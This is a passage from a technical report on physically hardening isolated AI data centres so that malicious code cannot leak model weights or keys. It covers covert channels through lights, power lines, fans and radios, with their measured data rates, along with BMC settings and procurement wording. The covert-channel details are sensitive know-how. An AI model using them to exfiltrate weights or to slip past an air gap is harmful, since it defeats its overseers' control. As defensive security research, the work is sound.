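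Two kinds of equipment are still worth asking the supplier about. They are serial console servers, which give staff a text login to switches and other machines when the main network is down, and network encryptors. Loughry and Umphress inferred from a diagram in the manual that the lights on a bank's data encryptor were wired to the unencrypted side, but they did not report a measurement. Thiergart and colleagues call for two encryptors in a row on every link between sites. Modern encryptors very likely don't have this flaw, but one that did could leak the data it is meant to protect.

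Malicious code can signal through an ordinary activity light by controlling how busy the device is, as Loughry and Umphress pointed out, so it doesn't need a light that leaks by accident. On an isolated network where the defender assumes compromise, who controls a light therefore matters more than its class. For example, the identity light on a compute tray would normally be Class I, yet the BMC can flash it on command. Lights that software can switch directly should be removed before lights that only reflect activity, and a power light wired straight to the supply can wait.

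Loughry and Umphress preferred to slow the lights by setting a minimum flash length, rather than cover them. This prevents accidental leaks but doesn't stop a key from being leaked deliberately. A light that can't flash for less than 20 milliseconds can still send roughly 50 bits a second, so sending a key takes about five seconds.

Published data rates vary with the receiver. Park and colleagues report that disk lights can be read from more than 30 meters away and take 10 to 100 seconds to send 256 bits. Guri reports hundreds of bits a second for keyboard lights read with a suitable optical sensor, and says cameras can read the lights on disks and network equipment from tens or hundreds of meters away.

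Some status lights can receive data as well as send it. According to KIT's *IT Security* (2021), a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany, researchers used a laser to exchange data with the built-in status lights of ordinary office devices at up to 25 meters, reaching 18,200 bits a second inward and 100,000 outward. In 2002 Loughry and Umphress had considered this kind of interception strictly one-way. The press release mentions printers and telephones, not servers. Whether a server's lights would respond in the same way probably depends on how the maker wired them, so a buyer who cares about incoming commands should ask the maker.

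All of these channels need a clear view of the light. Loughry and Umphress note that light is easier to contain than radio, because any opaque material stops it. In a windowless room the receiver has to be inside, and an escort is much more likely to question a laser on a stand than a phone. How much a light matters therefore depends mostly on what people can bring into the hall and which cameras are already there.

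### Parts that have to stay

A serious objection to removing these parts is that fans, power supplies and memory also give off signals that malicious code can influence, and a server can't run without them. If an operator removes every light, the attacker may just use the power supply instead.

Park and colleagues collected figures for several of these sources:

| Source | Time to send 256 bits | Range | Receiver |
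|---|---|---|---|
| Power supply noise | 5 seconds or more | 2.5 to 5 meters | Phone |
| Magnetic field from the processor | 6 to 50 seconds | Up to 1.5 meters | Phone or magnetic sensor |
| Power line | 30 to 300 seconds | Length of the line | Tap on the line or in the electrical panel |
| Memory | 128 to 256 seconds | 1 to 1.5 meters | Phone |
| Fan noise | 17 to 33 minutes | More than 8 meters | Phone |

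On these numbers, removing the indicator lights does little to stop an attacker who needs only a key, because the attacker can use the power supply to leak it in a few seconds.

The figures need some caution. Park and colleagues assume no interference and say real performance is often considerably worse. Most of the experiments used desktop computers, and an AI hall is far louder than an office. Guri's laboratory produced most of the air-gap experiments that Park and colleagues cite, so the agreement between the two surveys isn't independent confirmation. At least one figure is probably wrong. Park and colleagues give a dedicated receiver for memory signals a range of 30 centimeters, which is shorter than the range they give for a phone. If they meant 30 meters, the signal could cross a hall.

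One experiment used equipment more like a data center's. In *Data Exfiltration from Network-Isolated Virtual Computing Systems with Infrastructure Mediated Power Analysis*, Wolf, Larson and Thornton (2026) used a custom-built rack of several servers at Southern Methodist University in Texas, with no connection to an outside network. They varied the workload of one virtual machine, a computer simulated in software on one of the servers, and recorded the electricity supply at a nearby outlet on the same circuit. The recordings showed clearly whether the virtual machine was busy or idle.

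Wolf and colleagues concluded that the power line could carry at least one bit a second, enough to send a key in just over four minutes. When they added simulated noise about six times as powerful as the signal to the recordings, their best method still identified more than 95 percent of the samples correctly.

The researchers also calculated a generous theoretical maximum of 7.63 bits a second. Each sample covers about 1.3 seconds and overlaps the next by 90 percent, so neighboring samples contain mostly the same data. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't tested whether the server can switch between recognizable states that quickly.

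It is hard to say how far this applies to a GPU hall. The test rack ran on a 120-volt supply under what Wolf and colleagues call somewhat ideal conditions, and they collected too little data with other machines running to draw conclusions. A GB200 rack draws about 120 kilowatts through 48 power supplies that its trays share, so one tray's activity would be mixed with that of the other trays. The attacker would also need a measuring device on the same circuit, and the SL5 draft calls for power conditioning to prevent this kind of attack.

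On the other hand, GPUs change their power consumption by far more than one virtual machine does, and code that controls a training job could affect many GPUs at once. Wolf and colleagues have only a hypothesis about which component causes the effect, so we can't tell from the study whether shared power shelves would hide it or pass it on. The study is a good reason to lock the electrical panels and test the power conditioning with the racks running, but it isn't evidence that a GPU hall leaks one bit per second.

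### How much removal still achieves

The usual reply to the objection is that removal closes the easiest paths for leaking data and leaves less to shield and monitor. This is clearly right for model weights, because none of the parts that have to stay can send data nearly as fast as a Wi-Fi chip. At 50 bits a second, about the best rate that Park and colleagues report for power supply noise, sending a terabyte would take some 5,000 years.

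Removing parts also makes it harder for an attacker to send commands in. Of the 16 kinds of channel that Park and colleagues compare, only those using security cameras, speakers and heat work in both directions. Once the radios, cameras and audio parts are gone, an attacker who wants to send new instructions to code already inside can use only heat, at 8 bits an hour from less than half a meter away, and possibly the lights. This benefit is underrated, and most of it comes from the cheap removals.

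The case for removing indicator lights is much weaker when the concern is stolen keys. Without the lights, a receiver usually has to be within a few meters, rather than anywhere with a view of the aisle. Removal also closes a channel that noise in the hall doesn't affect, whereas the sound of one server's fans and power supplies is harder to pick out among thousands of other fans. Both changes help, but a phone left on top of a rack is already within a few meters. An operator worried about keys should spend first on keeping phones out and keeping the keys inside the chips.

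The claim about monitoring holds mainly for radios. In a hall without authorized radios, staff can treat any Wi-Fi or Bluetooth device that shows up on a scanner as a problem and go find it. Guri warns that monitoring other emissions produces many false alarms, because ordinary computers and screens emit signals all the time. A hall of GPU servers would presumably produce even more. Lights are again a special case, since a guard in a dark hall can spot a lit one without equipment.

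Shielding doesn't stop everything either. Park and colleagues note that low-frequency magnetic fields pass through the metal enclosures that block radio waves, so distance is the only defense against them. More importantly, many sites have no shielding for removals to simplify. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a gap analysis from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, finds that current data center standards rarely recommend sufficient controls on emissions outside classified settings. In an unshielded commercial building, it makes little sense to spend money on removing lights while everything else still radiates through the walls.

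Guri's main objection to hardening devices is that they lose functions, which makes it less practical on a wide scale. This hardly applies to radios and speakers, because an accelerator server loses nothing useful without them. It applies fully to lights, because technicians use them every day. Removing lights makes sense for Weight Enclaves and other rooms where the operator has already dealt with phones, cameras, USB ports and shielding, and where it would be a disaster if malicious code leaked a key or a page of research. Elsewhere, the software-controlled lights are worth disabling if that is easy, and the rest can stay on.

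## Choosing between switching off, unplugging, covering and leaving out

Turning off a Wi-Fi chip in a settings menu takes almost no effort, while getting a board without the chip can take months. Both satisfy a "no Wi-Fi" item on a checklist, but they differ in how hard it is to restore the Wi-Fi. An attacker who controls the machine's firmware, including the BMC and the BIOS (the program that starts the main computer), can reverse almost any change made in software, but can't add a missing chip remotely.

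### Seven options, from weakest to strongest

| Option | What undoes it | Cost | What an inspector can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver off in the operating system | Control of the operating system, or a reinstallation | Almost nothing | Nothing on the hardware |
| BIOS or BMC setting | Control of the firmware, an administrator's command, a reset or a new board | A script, sometimes a restart | Only what the firmware reports |
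| Fuse or strap | A new board; for a strap, also a person with the lid off | Little, if the chip or board supports it | A strap, but not a fuse |
| Module unplugged or never ordered | A person who plugs one in, or a complete spare part | Nothing at purchase, downtime later | An empty connector |
| Light covered | A cover that falls off, or a replaced drive or tray | Seconds per light | The cover, from the aisle |
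| Component unpopulated | A standard board fitted during a repair | A special version to order, test and stock | Empty solder pads, with the lid off |
| Board redesigned | A standard board, if it still fits | Engineering work and a long wait | No pads or wiring for the part |

Switching off a driver only stops the operating system from using a part in the normal way. Code that controls the operating system can load the driver again, and a part that belongs to the BMC doesn't need the driver.

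A fuse here is a tiny element inside a chip that the manufacturer burns to fix a setting permanently. A strap is a connection on the board, such as a jumper or a resistor, that determines how a chip behaves. If a strap cuts the power to a radio, no firmware can turn the radio on, but if the firmware merely reads the strap at startup, compromised firmware can ignore it. A buyer who is told that a "hardware switch" disables a part should ask which kind it is.

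The order in the table assumes a remote attacker. A bribed technician can plug a module back in within minutes but can't undo a burned fuse, so a site more worried about its own staff might rank fuses higher. Nearly every option also fails if a repair uses a standard spare part.

### What protects a firmware setting

Dell documents its BMC's protections in detail, so they are a good test of how far to trust a setting. According to Dell's *iDRAC9 Security Configuration Guide* (2021), 14th-generation servers check their BIOS and BMC firmware against keys burned into the hardware. The BMC also rejects any firmware update without a valid signature.

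These checks make it hard to install fake firmware. They protect much less against flaws in genuine firmware, because an attacker can use a flaw to take over the firmware after it has passed the check. The state attackers that Thiergart and colleagues plan for presumably know of flaws that Dell doesn't. Dell keeps an earlier version of much of the firmware on the server so that administrators can go back to it after a bad update. A buyer should ask whether this could restore a version with a known security hole.

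Lockdown mode is a further protection that blocks changes to firmware and important settings. On the XE9785, an eight-GPU AI server, it needs one of the two paid BMC licenses named in Dell's technical guide (2025). Dell's *iDRAC9 System Lockdown* (2023) advertises that administrators can turn the mode on and off in production without a restart, and Dell's *iDRAC* support page gives the single command for doing so. Lockdown works well against accidental changes by administrators, which Dell designed it to prevent, but it is much weaker against someone who has administrator rights on the BMC and can run the same command.

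A setting can also do less than its name suggests. Recent Dell servers, including the XE9785, have a front USB port that connects a laptop directly to the BMC. According to Dell's *PowerEdge* support article on this port, updated in March 2026, the BIOS option "All Ports Off" disables it only while the server is running, so the port works again when the server is off but still plugged in. Disabling it completely appears to require a separate BMC setting, which leaves the port on by default. The green light beside the port comes on whatever the settings are, so an inspector can't use it to tell whether the port is disabled.

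An isolated site should still use these settings, since a script can apply them to thousands of machines in a day. They stop ordinary mistakes and less capable intruders, but they shouldn't be the only thing keeping a radio off.

### Radios

An operator can leave out Quick Sync 2, Dell's optional Bluetooth and Wi-Fi module, or disable it in its settings. Malhotra and colleagues list three values for its access setting. "Read-write" gives a phone the full capabilities of the BMC, "read-only" lets it view information, and "disabled" stops the module from activating. A separate setting turns off Wi-Fi, but Bluetooth may stay active.

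Dell's documents also appear to conflict on read-only mode. Malhotra and colleagues write that Wi-Fi works only in read-write mode, but according to Dell's manual for the MX7000 chassis, read-only mode gives access over both Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. The behavior may have changed between versions. An operator relying on the setting would have to test it on each version.

All of these settings are in the BMC, and administrators can easily change them from its web page or command line. *Configuring iDRAC Quick Sync* describes the process for Dell's older near-field cover. A user needs one particular privilege, the change takes effect without a restart, and the BMC logs it. If the log is copied to another machine, the entry would expose an intruder who used the normal menu, but an attacker who controls the firmware may not leave an entry.

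Ordering the server without the module avoids the problem and costs nothing, because the module is an optional extra. An inspector can check by eye that the module is absent. For the R750xa, a Dell server that takes GPUs, Dell publishes drawings of the left control panel with and without the module. The BMC also reports whether a module is present, which is convenient for finding forgotten modules across a fleet but is weak evidence that a suspect machine has none.

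Dell's main AI servers may have no radio to switch off or remove. Dell's XE9785 guide lists "Mobility" as "Not supported" for both the XE9785 and the older XE9680. Dell doesn't define the term, but it probably refers to management by phone. The descriptions of the XE9785's two control panels also mention no wireless module. A buyer should get Dell to confirm in writing that the server has no radio.

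Removing modules later is much more expensive, because Quick Sync 2 can't be unplugged while the server is running. If two technicians need 15 minutes to shut down, open and restart each server, a fleet of 20,000 would take 10,000 hours of staff time, on top of the lost computing time.

Workstations often have a Wi-Fi card in a socket, which a technician can pull out. A radio soldered to the board, as in many small computers, is harder to deal with. Removing its antenna only shortens its range, so a receiver in the next rack might still pick up the signal. If the manufacturer sells a version without the radio, the operator should buy that, and otherwise keep the device off the isolated network. This applies to NVIDIA's DGX Spark, even if researchers would find it convenient to use there.

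### Buzzers, microphones and audio circuits

The documented GB200 and GB300 racks have no audio parts to remove, so this work mostly concerns older servers, workstations and the small computers around the racks.

Some boards have a BIOS option that silences the buzzer, but compromised firmware can turn it back on. Other boards have a small speaker on a cable, which a technician can unplug. If the buzzer is soldered on, a technician can cut it off. The machine then loses the beeps that signal a startup failure, but on a server the BMC usually logs the same failure. The bigger drawback may be a dispute over the warranty. Dell warns in the XE9785 guide that damage from hardware it hasn't validated voids the warranty, and a customer who cuts a part off the board can expect no better treatment. Because a buzzer could transmit so little data, cutting it off makes sense only inside a Weight Enclave,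 and even there it would be better to ask for boards without one.

The BMC chip may have an audio function that nobody uses. Chips made for many kinds of small computer often include a digital audio interface, because one design then suits more customers. The interface can't make or record sound without a converter, a speaker or microphone, and wiring between them. The buyer should therefore ask the board's designer whether the audio pins connect to anything, and look for a converter chip on the board. If the pins aren't connected to anything, there is nothing to remove and no reason to pay for a different BMC chip.

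Microphones have to be physically absent, because tape muffles sound without reliably stopping it and whoever controls the device can reverse a software mute. For a product like the NanoKVM, that means choosing a model without a microphone, or having someone unsolder it and photograph the result.

Monitors on service carts should have no speakers or microphone either, which is easy to arrange because plain monitors are common and cheap.

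### Sensors that stay and sensors that can go

Temperature, power and coolant leak sensors have to stay. Cooling depends on the temperature sensors, and power readings show when supplies are overloaded or failing. In a liquid-cooled rack, an unnoticed leak can destroy very expensive equipment. Dell's manual for iDRAC10, its newest BMC, has a separate section on leak detection. The switch that detects an opened case should also stay because it helps the defender. Dell lists this feature on the XE9785.

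Motion, light and sound sensors can be removed, because no accelerator server needs them for cooling or power. Keeping edge servers out of the hall avoids most of them, and the vibration sensors inside hard disks can stay.

An operator can limit who sees the readings from the sensors that remain. Malicious code that receives a signal through heat has to read a temperature somewhere. Dell's iDRAC10 manual covers creating restricted user roles, turning off the direct connection between the operating system and the BMC, and blocking the main computer from changing BMC settings. Turning off the connection closes one route from the main computer to the BMC's readings. But processors and GPUs also report their own temperatures to the operating system, so the operator would have to limit those readings to administrators as well. Neither step stops an attacker who controls the operating system or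 the BMC. For a channel of at most 8 bits an hour, these steps are worth taking only if they require no more than configuration changes.

Where the readings go matters more. Building management systems often collect temperature and power data, and sometimes the company that maintains the cooling can see it too. Software on the servers affects both heat and power use, so detailed readings that cross the air gap become a data path out of the isolated network. The operator should keep detailed readings inside that network. If the building's systems need data, infrequent totals for a whole row of racks should usually be enough.

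### Six ways to deal with a light

**Software control** takes the least work, since an administrator may be able to turn off thousands of lights in an afternoon, but the same commands turn them back on. Dell's iDRAC10 manual lists a storage function that makes component lights blink, so software can probably control drive lights on servers with iDRAC10 too. A light that is off may still be able to receive a signal, because its diode is still wired in.

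**Tape** blocks light in both directions, whatever the firmware does. In a guest article for Tripwire, a security company, Kim Crawley calls opaque tape the simplest measure and says a roll costs under five dollars, delivered. The labor costs more than the tape. If covering one light takes ten seconds, the 519 listed lights in a GB200 rack take about an hour and a half, and the 577,000 in a 20,000-tray fleet take about 1,600 hours, or 3,200 if the site requires two people in the room. Covering only the four control panel lights on each compute tray would take about 220 hours, or 440 with two people.

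These figures are affordable for a site with 80,000 GPUs, but the covers need upkeep. Tape can peel in warm air, let light through if it is thin, or block an air vent if it is badly placed. A replacement drive may arrive with its lights uncovered. Opaque stickers cut to size would be neater than duct tape. Staff can check the work by turning off the room lights and walking down the aisle.

**Removing the light guides**, the clear plastic rods that carry light from the circuit board to the front panel, only partly hides the indicator lights. It leaves the electronics alone and may be quick, depending on the design. But the lights still shine inside the case, and on an air-cooled server some of that light will escape through the ventilation holes that cover much of the front.

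**Unpopulated lights** are the most permanent of the six options, because firmware can't turn them back on and there is no tape to fall off. The buyer has to find a factory willing to make a version without the lights, and technicians need another way to find failed machines. The order should also name the drives, network cards and power supplies, because each may come from a different supplier.

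**A closed, solid rack door** hides the lights on everything behind it, including the switches and power shelves. A mesh door hides little because it is mostly holes. The SL5 draft already requires shielded racks in Weight Enclaves, and a shielded door should also block nearly all the light, except perhaps some that passes straight through the air vents. In those racks, covering or removing the lights therefore adds protection mainly while someone has the door open.

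**A windowless room** hides the lights from anyone outside the building, but not from a phone or security camera in the aisle. It is probably enough for the less restricted part of the network, provided the operator controls the cameras.

Buyers should avoid options that add lights. The XE9680 comes with either a plain security cover or one with a small LCD screen. The screen would add another software-controlled display to the front of the server, where the other lights may already be taped over. The Quick Sync module also has a status light, so leaving it out removes that light along with the two radios.

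### Does "removed or disabled" hold up?

The SL5 draft's phrase "physically removed or disabled" rules out switching a part off through a menu setting only if "physically" applies to both verbs. A company that accredits its own facility in a hurry could easily read it as applying only to "removed", which would make a menu setting enough.

That reading fails against the attacker the draft describes. Someone who controls the BMC can change a BMC setting, and someone who controls the operating system can reload a driver. A strap that works only if the firmware obeys it has the same weakness. Unplugging the module, cutting the power with a strap or leaving the chip off the board would still work, because the attacker would need a person inside the Red Zone to undo it. A fuse also works if the chip enforces it without help from the firmware.

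There is a reasonable case for keeping "disabled" in the text. A company working to the draft's six-month timetable can change a setting on thousands of installed machines in a day but can't open every case in a week. Shielded walls and radio scanners also limit what a reactivated radio could do. These are good reasons to allow settings temporarily, but not to accept them in new equipment, where leaving out an optional radio costs nothing.

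NIST's SC-15(1), as Open Security Architecture reproduces it, has organizations choose whether the disconnection of cameras, microphones and similar devices is "physical", "logical" or both. A buyer could use this distinction to require that radios be absent or, failing that, physically disconnected so that no firmware can reconnect them.

### Decision table

The second column gives the weakest acceptable option for new equipment, assuming the attacker controls the firmware. "Enclave" means a Weight Enclave.

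| Part | Weakest acceptable option | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Optional radio module, such as Quick Sync 2 | Order without it and inspect the panel | The BMC controls its settings, and leaving it out is free |
| Wi-Fi card in a socket | Unplug it | Anyone can see the empty socket |
| Radio soldered to a board | Buy a version without it, or keep the device off the isolated network | Removing the antenna only shortens the range |
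| Microphone | Unpopulated | Software can reverse a mute, and tape only muffles sound |
| Speaker | Unplug it or leave it out | Two speakers can form a link without a microphone |
| Buzzer | Unpopulated or cut off in an enclave; leave it elsewhere | It can carry little, and altering boards risks the warranty |
| Audio function in the BMC chip | Confirm that its pins connect to nothing | It needs other parts to make or record sound |
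| Temperature, power and leak sensors | Keep them, and restrict the readings | The machine needs them to run safely |
| Motion and light sensors | Choose equipment without them | An accelerator server doesn't need them |
| Lights in an enclave with shielded racks | Closed doors | The door covers every light at once |
| Lights in an enclave without shielded racks | Opaque covers, with unpopulated lights in the next order | Firmware can't remove a cover |
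| Lights elsewhere on the isolated network | Windowless room and controlled cameras | The cost of removal outweighs the benefit |

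## Getting altered servers from hyperscale and Open Compute suppliers

A buyer can already get accelerator servers without radios, microphones or speakers, mostly by leaving options off the order and having the supplier confirm in writing that the remaining parts are absent. Servers without indicator lights are harder to get because a factory has to build a special version, and whether it will do so depends on who owns the design. A cloud company that designs its own boards can leave off almost anything. A buyer of Open Compute equipment can replace some of the boards. A buyer of NVIDIA's newest racks may be able to change little except the drives, the doors and the equipment around the trays.

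### Who decides what is on the board

Four kinds of company influence the design of a server. The chip maker decides what its chips can do and usually supplies a reference design, which is a board design that other companies copy or adapt. An original design manufacturer (ODM), such as Wistron or Pegatron in Taiwan, designs and builds servers that other companies use or sell under their own names. A server brand, such as Dell or Lenovo, chooses the features, sells the machine and is responsible for its safety and repairs. The largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, often skip the brand and order directly from an ODM, sometimes based on their own designs.

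The company that owns a board's drawings decides what goes on it. An ODM that builds a server for a brand is unlikely to change it for one of the brand's customers, because the brand has signed the safety declarations and has to honor the warranty. A single tray contains boards whose drawings belong to different companies, and if one company refuses to make a version without lights, some of the lights stay. Before negotiating, a buyer should ask the supplier who owns the drawings for each board.

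### Where in the factory a part can be left out

Manufacturers use numbered levels to describe how complete a server is. Level 10 is a finished, tested server or tray, and Level 11 is a full rack with its cables and switches. Companies use the lower levels less consistently, so the table describes the stages in words.

| Stage | Who usually controls it | What a buyer can have left out | What it takes |
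|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Chip maker | Functions inside a chip, such as an unused audio interface | Years of notice and a very large customer |
| Board design | Owner of the drawings | Any part, with its wiring and solder pads | A new design and a full round of tests |
| Soldering parts to the bare board | ODM, following the owner's parts list | Lights, buzzers, microphones and soldered radios | A new version number and changes to the factory's tests |
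| Server assembly (Level 10) | ODM or server brand | Radio modules, cabled speakers, light guides, some cards | A line on the order, if the part is optional |
| Rack assembly (Level 11) | ODM, server brand or a specialist firm | Particular switches, power shelves and mesh doors | Choosing other equipment |
| Installation | Buyer | Whatever a technician can unplug or cover | Staff time |

A factory leaves a part unpopulated at the soldering stage. A machine places parts on the bare board from a list, an oven melts the solder, and cameras compare the result with a reference image. An engineer can delete a light from the list in minutes, but every board will then fail the camera inspection until somebody changes the reference image, and the boards may fail an electrical test too. The factory also needs a new version number so that nobody mixes the altered boards with ordinary ones. This work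 costs far more than the few cents the light is worth.

Almost no buyer can order changes to a chip. Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to negotiate security features with accelerator makers while the chip is still being designed, because the features take years to develop. Those companies would waste their influence by asking for the removal of an audio interface that connects to nothing.

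### A hyperscaler's own design

Google, which designs its own servers, is the best-known precedent for removing hardware for security reasons. It tells cloud customers that these servers leave out unnecessary components such as video cards and peripheral connectors, because such parts can introduce vulnerabilities. The claim comes from a sales document and outsiders can't easily check it. Google also doesn't say there whether the servers have indicator lights.

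Facebook had stripped down its servers for a different reason, which was efficiency. When it started the Open Compute Project in 2011, its engineers had removed anything that didn't help with that. The servers saved enough money and electricity that other companies bought similar machines. This helps a buyer who wants no buzzer or decorative front cover, because leaving them out saves the supplier money too. But a designer trying to cut costs will keep the lights, because they cost almost nothing and save technicians a lot of time.

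Cloudflare, which runs a worldwide network that speeds up and protects websites, worked with Lenovo on a replaceable BMC card in the DC-SCM format. The Open Compute Project's published specification, *Project Argus* (2023), includes three lights on the front of the card, for power, identity and system status. Since the card was for its own servers, Cloudflare could have omitted the lights, but it had no reason to.

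The same document contains a rare published lead time. According to a form at the end, the card would not be generally available within 120 days, because it would go on sale only as part of a complete server, in about 400 days. That figure includes developing the server, so it overstates the time needed to leave a few lights off an existing card. It is still more than twice the SL5 draft's six-month timetable.

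A hyperscaler can get a server without the unwanted parts if it rules them out early in the design, but it doesn't control the boards it buys from others. A company that designs its own AI chips, as Google does, can exclude the parts from nearly the whole machine, but one that puts NVIDIA's GPUs and network cards in its own tray needs NVIDIA's cooperation to exclude them from those components.

### An Open Compute design: the network card

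The Open Compute Project (OCP) specification for network cards is an obstacle to removing their lights. *OCP NIC 3.0 Design Specification* (2019), which defines a widely used type of plug-in network card, requires each port to have two lights: a green or amber one that shows the state of the link, and a green one that blinks when data is moving. In other respects, OCP specifications seem to give smaller buyers some of a hyperscaler's freedom, because they are public and a company can follow them without paying a license fee.

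The rule has one gap. A four-port card may not have room for lights on its front edge, so it can send port status to the server's main board over a set of wires called the scan chain. Port lights on the main board are optional, so a four-port card in a server without them would show no port status and, on a literal reading, still comply.

This gap seldom applies to AI servers, because their fastest cards usually have one or two large ports, and the specification requires lights on the card itself where there is room. NVIDIA's ConnectX-8 card in this format has two lights per port. The 2019 specification recommends a slow activity light, flashing between once every two seconds and five times a second. Even at one bit per flash, five flashes a second would transmit a 256-bit key in less than a minute.

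The OCP NIC 3.0 requirement for port lights is a condition for claiming compliance, not a law. A buyer can order a card that "meets OCP NIC 3.0 except for the port lights", if a card maker will build one. A card without lights would plug into the same slot and carry the same data. The specification also provides a substitute for the lights, because the server can read the card's link speed through the management interface.

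Card makers already build versions for particular customers. Slides from the Open Compute Project's network card group show one vendor supplying an ejector handle to one customer and an internal lock to two others, while another vendor supports every type of fastening. This shows that makers can keep several versions of one card in production, although a different latch is a mechanical change, and they had a clear commercial reason to agree because large customers asked for it.

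Anyone writing an order should also check the current specification, because the Open Compute Project (OCP) has since accepted version 1.6. If the newer version still requires the lights, the cheapest fix for everyone would be an amendment that makes them optional. OCP's modular server work offers a model for this. According to an OCP slide, a main board with fewer than the recommended number of connectors is still compliant, though it may not suit every use.

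### An Open Compute design: the management card

The DC-SCM, a separate card that holds a server's management and security hardware, is the strongest argument for buying to OCP specifications. Cloudflare's *Introducing the Project Argus Datacenter-ready Secure Control Module design specification* (2023) explains that the company's engineers can change this hardware by modifying or replacing the card, without redesigning the main board. Cloudflare's main board needed at least 14 layers of circuitry in expensive material, while the card needed only eight or ten layers of cheaper material, so customizing the card costs much less than customizing the main board.

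Replacing the card can also remove several lights at once. Lenovo's *LEDs and buttons on Datacenter Secure Control Module (DC-SCM)* shows that the card holds the lights for power, identity, system health, and the management port's link and activity. The identity light is among the first worth removing.

Power lights are a low priority only when they are wired straight to the supply. On the Project Argus card, the power light connects to a small programmable chip whose firmware an administrator can update remotely. A buyer can't see how a light is wired from the front of the machine, so they need the wiring diagram. Cloudflare and Lenovo published the Argus diagram and parts list, so a buyer can check the design for unwanted parts before buying.

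Several companies could make an altered card. Electronic Design lists Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft among the companies adopting the DC-SCM format, which gives manufacturers a reason to support it. Open Compute Project's *PEGATRON OCP DC-SCM 2.0* lists a security chip as optional on Pegatron's card, so the company already sells the card with and without that part. Flex (2025) offers two models for successive versions of the standard. Antmicro (2025), an engineering company, has released a complete open-source reference design for DC-SCM 2.1, which a buyer could alter and take to a factory.

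Swapping one company's card for another's is harder than it might seem because the DC-SCM 2.0 standard left several choices to the designer. Cloudflare had to document its own decisions on the connector's wiring, the lock and the faceplate. If the firmware on a Project Argus card doesn't recognize the main board, the BMC falls back to a basic mode that can turn the machine on and off, offer a remote console and accept new firmware, with the fans running at 80 percent. This mode is adequate for recovering a server but not for running thousands of them.

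Security features add another obstacle. The manufacturer of a Project Argus card burns keys into a security chip, which then accepts only firmware that matches them. This is good protection, but a buyer with a card from a second company needs firmware signed for that card and suited to the first company's server. Lenovo also allows only technicians certified by its service organization to replace the card, according to its *System I/O board replacement (trained technicians only)*.

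In practice, a buyer can replace the BMC board alone, but should have the server maker do it in the factory. The buyer would ask for the same server with a different version of that one card, and for firmware, warranty and safety papers that cover the combination. If the buyer instead fitted thousands of cards from another supplier after delivery, it would be responsible for all three.

### OCP's security reviews

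OCP also publishes security documents, where a rule against unneeded hardware would fit well. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, an article promoting a review service from the test company Keysight, describes two of them. S.A.F.E., from 2023, is a process in which approved outside reviewers examine a device and publish a report. It has no pass mark. S.O.L.I.D., from January 2026, supplies the requirements for reviewers to check against.

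The requirements quoted in the article concern firmware signatures, encryption and secure startup. One of them, S.O.L.I.D.'s mandatory protection against firmware rollback, is useful here. None concerns radios, microphones, lights or unused parts. However, the article gives no examples from S.O.L.I.D.'s "Hardware" category, so a buyer would need to read that category in full before concluding that OCP has no such rule.

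The review process may be more useful than the requirements. Suppliers often regard a full parts list as a trade secret and may refuse to give it to a customer. A reviewer whom both sides trust could compare the list with the buyer's exclusions and report only the matches. The best time to do this is during design. The article suggests an early review, when a correction takes "just meeting time", though S.O.L.I.D. doesn't prescribe this.

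### A vendor's closed rack

A single vendor designs a closed rack as a unit, so the customer chooses among a few options. NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 racks are nearly closed, although server makers such as Lenovo sell their own versions. Customers may have less choice with the next generation, Vera Rubin.

In 2025 Tom's Hardware reported a claim by the bank J.P. Morgan that NVIDIA would supply finished Level 10 trays for this generation, with processors, GPUs and cooling already installed. Hyperscalers and ODMs had previously been able to build their own main boards and cooling. The change would leave ODMs with very little design work, but Tom's Hardware marked the claim as unofficial.

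When an analyst raised this on the November 2025 earnings call of Wistron, one of the ODMs concerned, the company replied that it continues to handle the work and expects no major impact, according to the market research firm TrendForce (2025). But a factory can keep all its assembly work and still lose its say over the design, and a buyer who wants a part left out needs to know who controls the design.

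Later evidence supports this view but doesn't settle the matter. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, expects "much more limited hyperscaler customisation" in the Vera Rubin rack. Wang reported in *Vera Rubin compute tray design unfinalized as Nvidia pushes supply diversification* (DIGITIMES, March 2026) that the design was still open a few months before mass production. By the end of May, NVIDIA (2026) had announced that Taiwan's leading server makers were manufacturing the systems at scale, which is compatible with both accounts. The safest assumption for a buyer is that ODMs build the trays and NVIDIA decides what is on them. If the largest cloud companies can't change the main board, an AI company ordering for one secure hall probably can't either.

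Some parts of the tray are still separate. StorageReview describes a central board that replaces most of the cables, with modular bays for the network cards. SemiAnalysis' *VR NVL72 Component BoM and Power Budget Model* lists a "host CPU management module" apart from the main boards. If that module is a replaceable card, NVIDIA could offer a version without lights and keep the rest of the tray unchanged. A buyer would do better to ask about this module and the network cards than about the whole tray.

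Buyers can more easily choose much of the equipment around the trays. Management switches and power equipment have about a third of the listed lights in a GB200 rack, and other companies make many of these products. A buyer can replace a switch without redesigning a computer, but NVIDIA must approve the substitute if it is to support the rack. The buyer can also specify solid doors.

A buyer of a closed rack such as the GB200 or GB300 needs only a written guarantee and a check that it contains no radios or audio parts. Trays without lights are realistic only if NVIDIA decides to offer them, so the buyer should plan to hide the lights behind doors or covers instead.

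### Ready-made versions without radios

Makers of business laptops have long sold versions without a Wi-Fi card, camera or microphone to governments and defense companies. These sales show that security customers can get a special version when enough of them want the same one. The change is also easy for laptop makers, because the wireless card and camera are usually separate modules that the factory can leave out. Dell's Quick Sync radio is a comparable module in servers.

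Many server boards have indicator lights, and few customers want them removed. Sipeed explained the microphone on its NanoKVM by saying that every optional part doubles the number of versions a factory has to make and stock, and the same applies to lights. AI companies would do better to agree on one exclusion list than to send suppliers five slightly different ones. The SL5 Task Force, which already brings several of these companies together, could write it.

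### What to write into the order

NIST's control SA-4, which the SL5 draft includes, requires organizations to put their security requirements, the documentation they expect and the acceptance criteria into the purchase contract. Thiergart and colleagues use it to ask for protected accelerators and shielded racks, but don't mention leaving parts out. A buyer can also use it to list parts the servers must not contain. The wording below is a starting point for a lawyer and a hardware engineer.

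| Subject | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Radios | No equipment or spare part shall contain a component designed to transmit or receive radio signals, whether or not it is enabled. |
| Audio and cameras | No equipment or spare part shall contain a microphone, speaker, buzzer or camera, or a connected audio converter. |
| Lights, for enclaves only | No light shall be visible from outside the closed equipment. |
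| Sensors to keep | The supplier shall keep all temperature, power, leak and case-opening sensors. |
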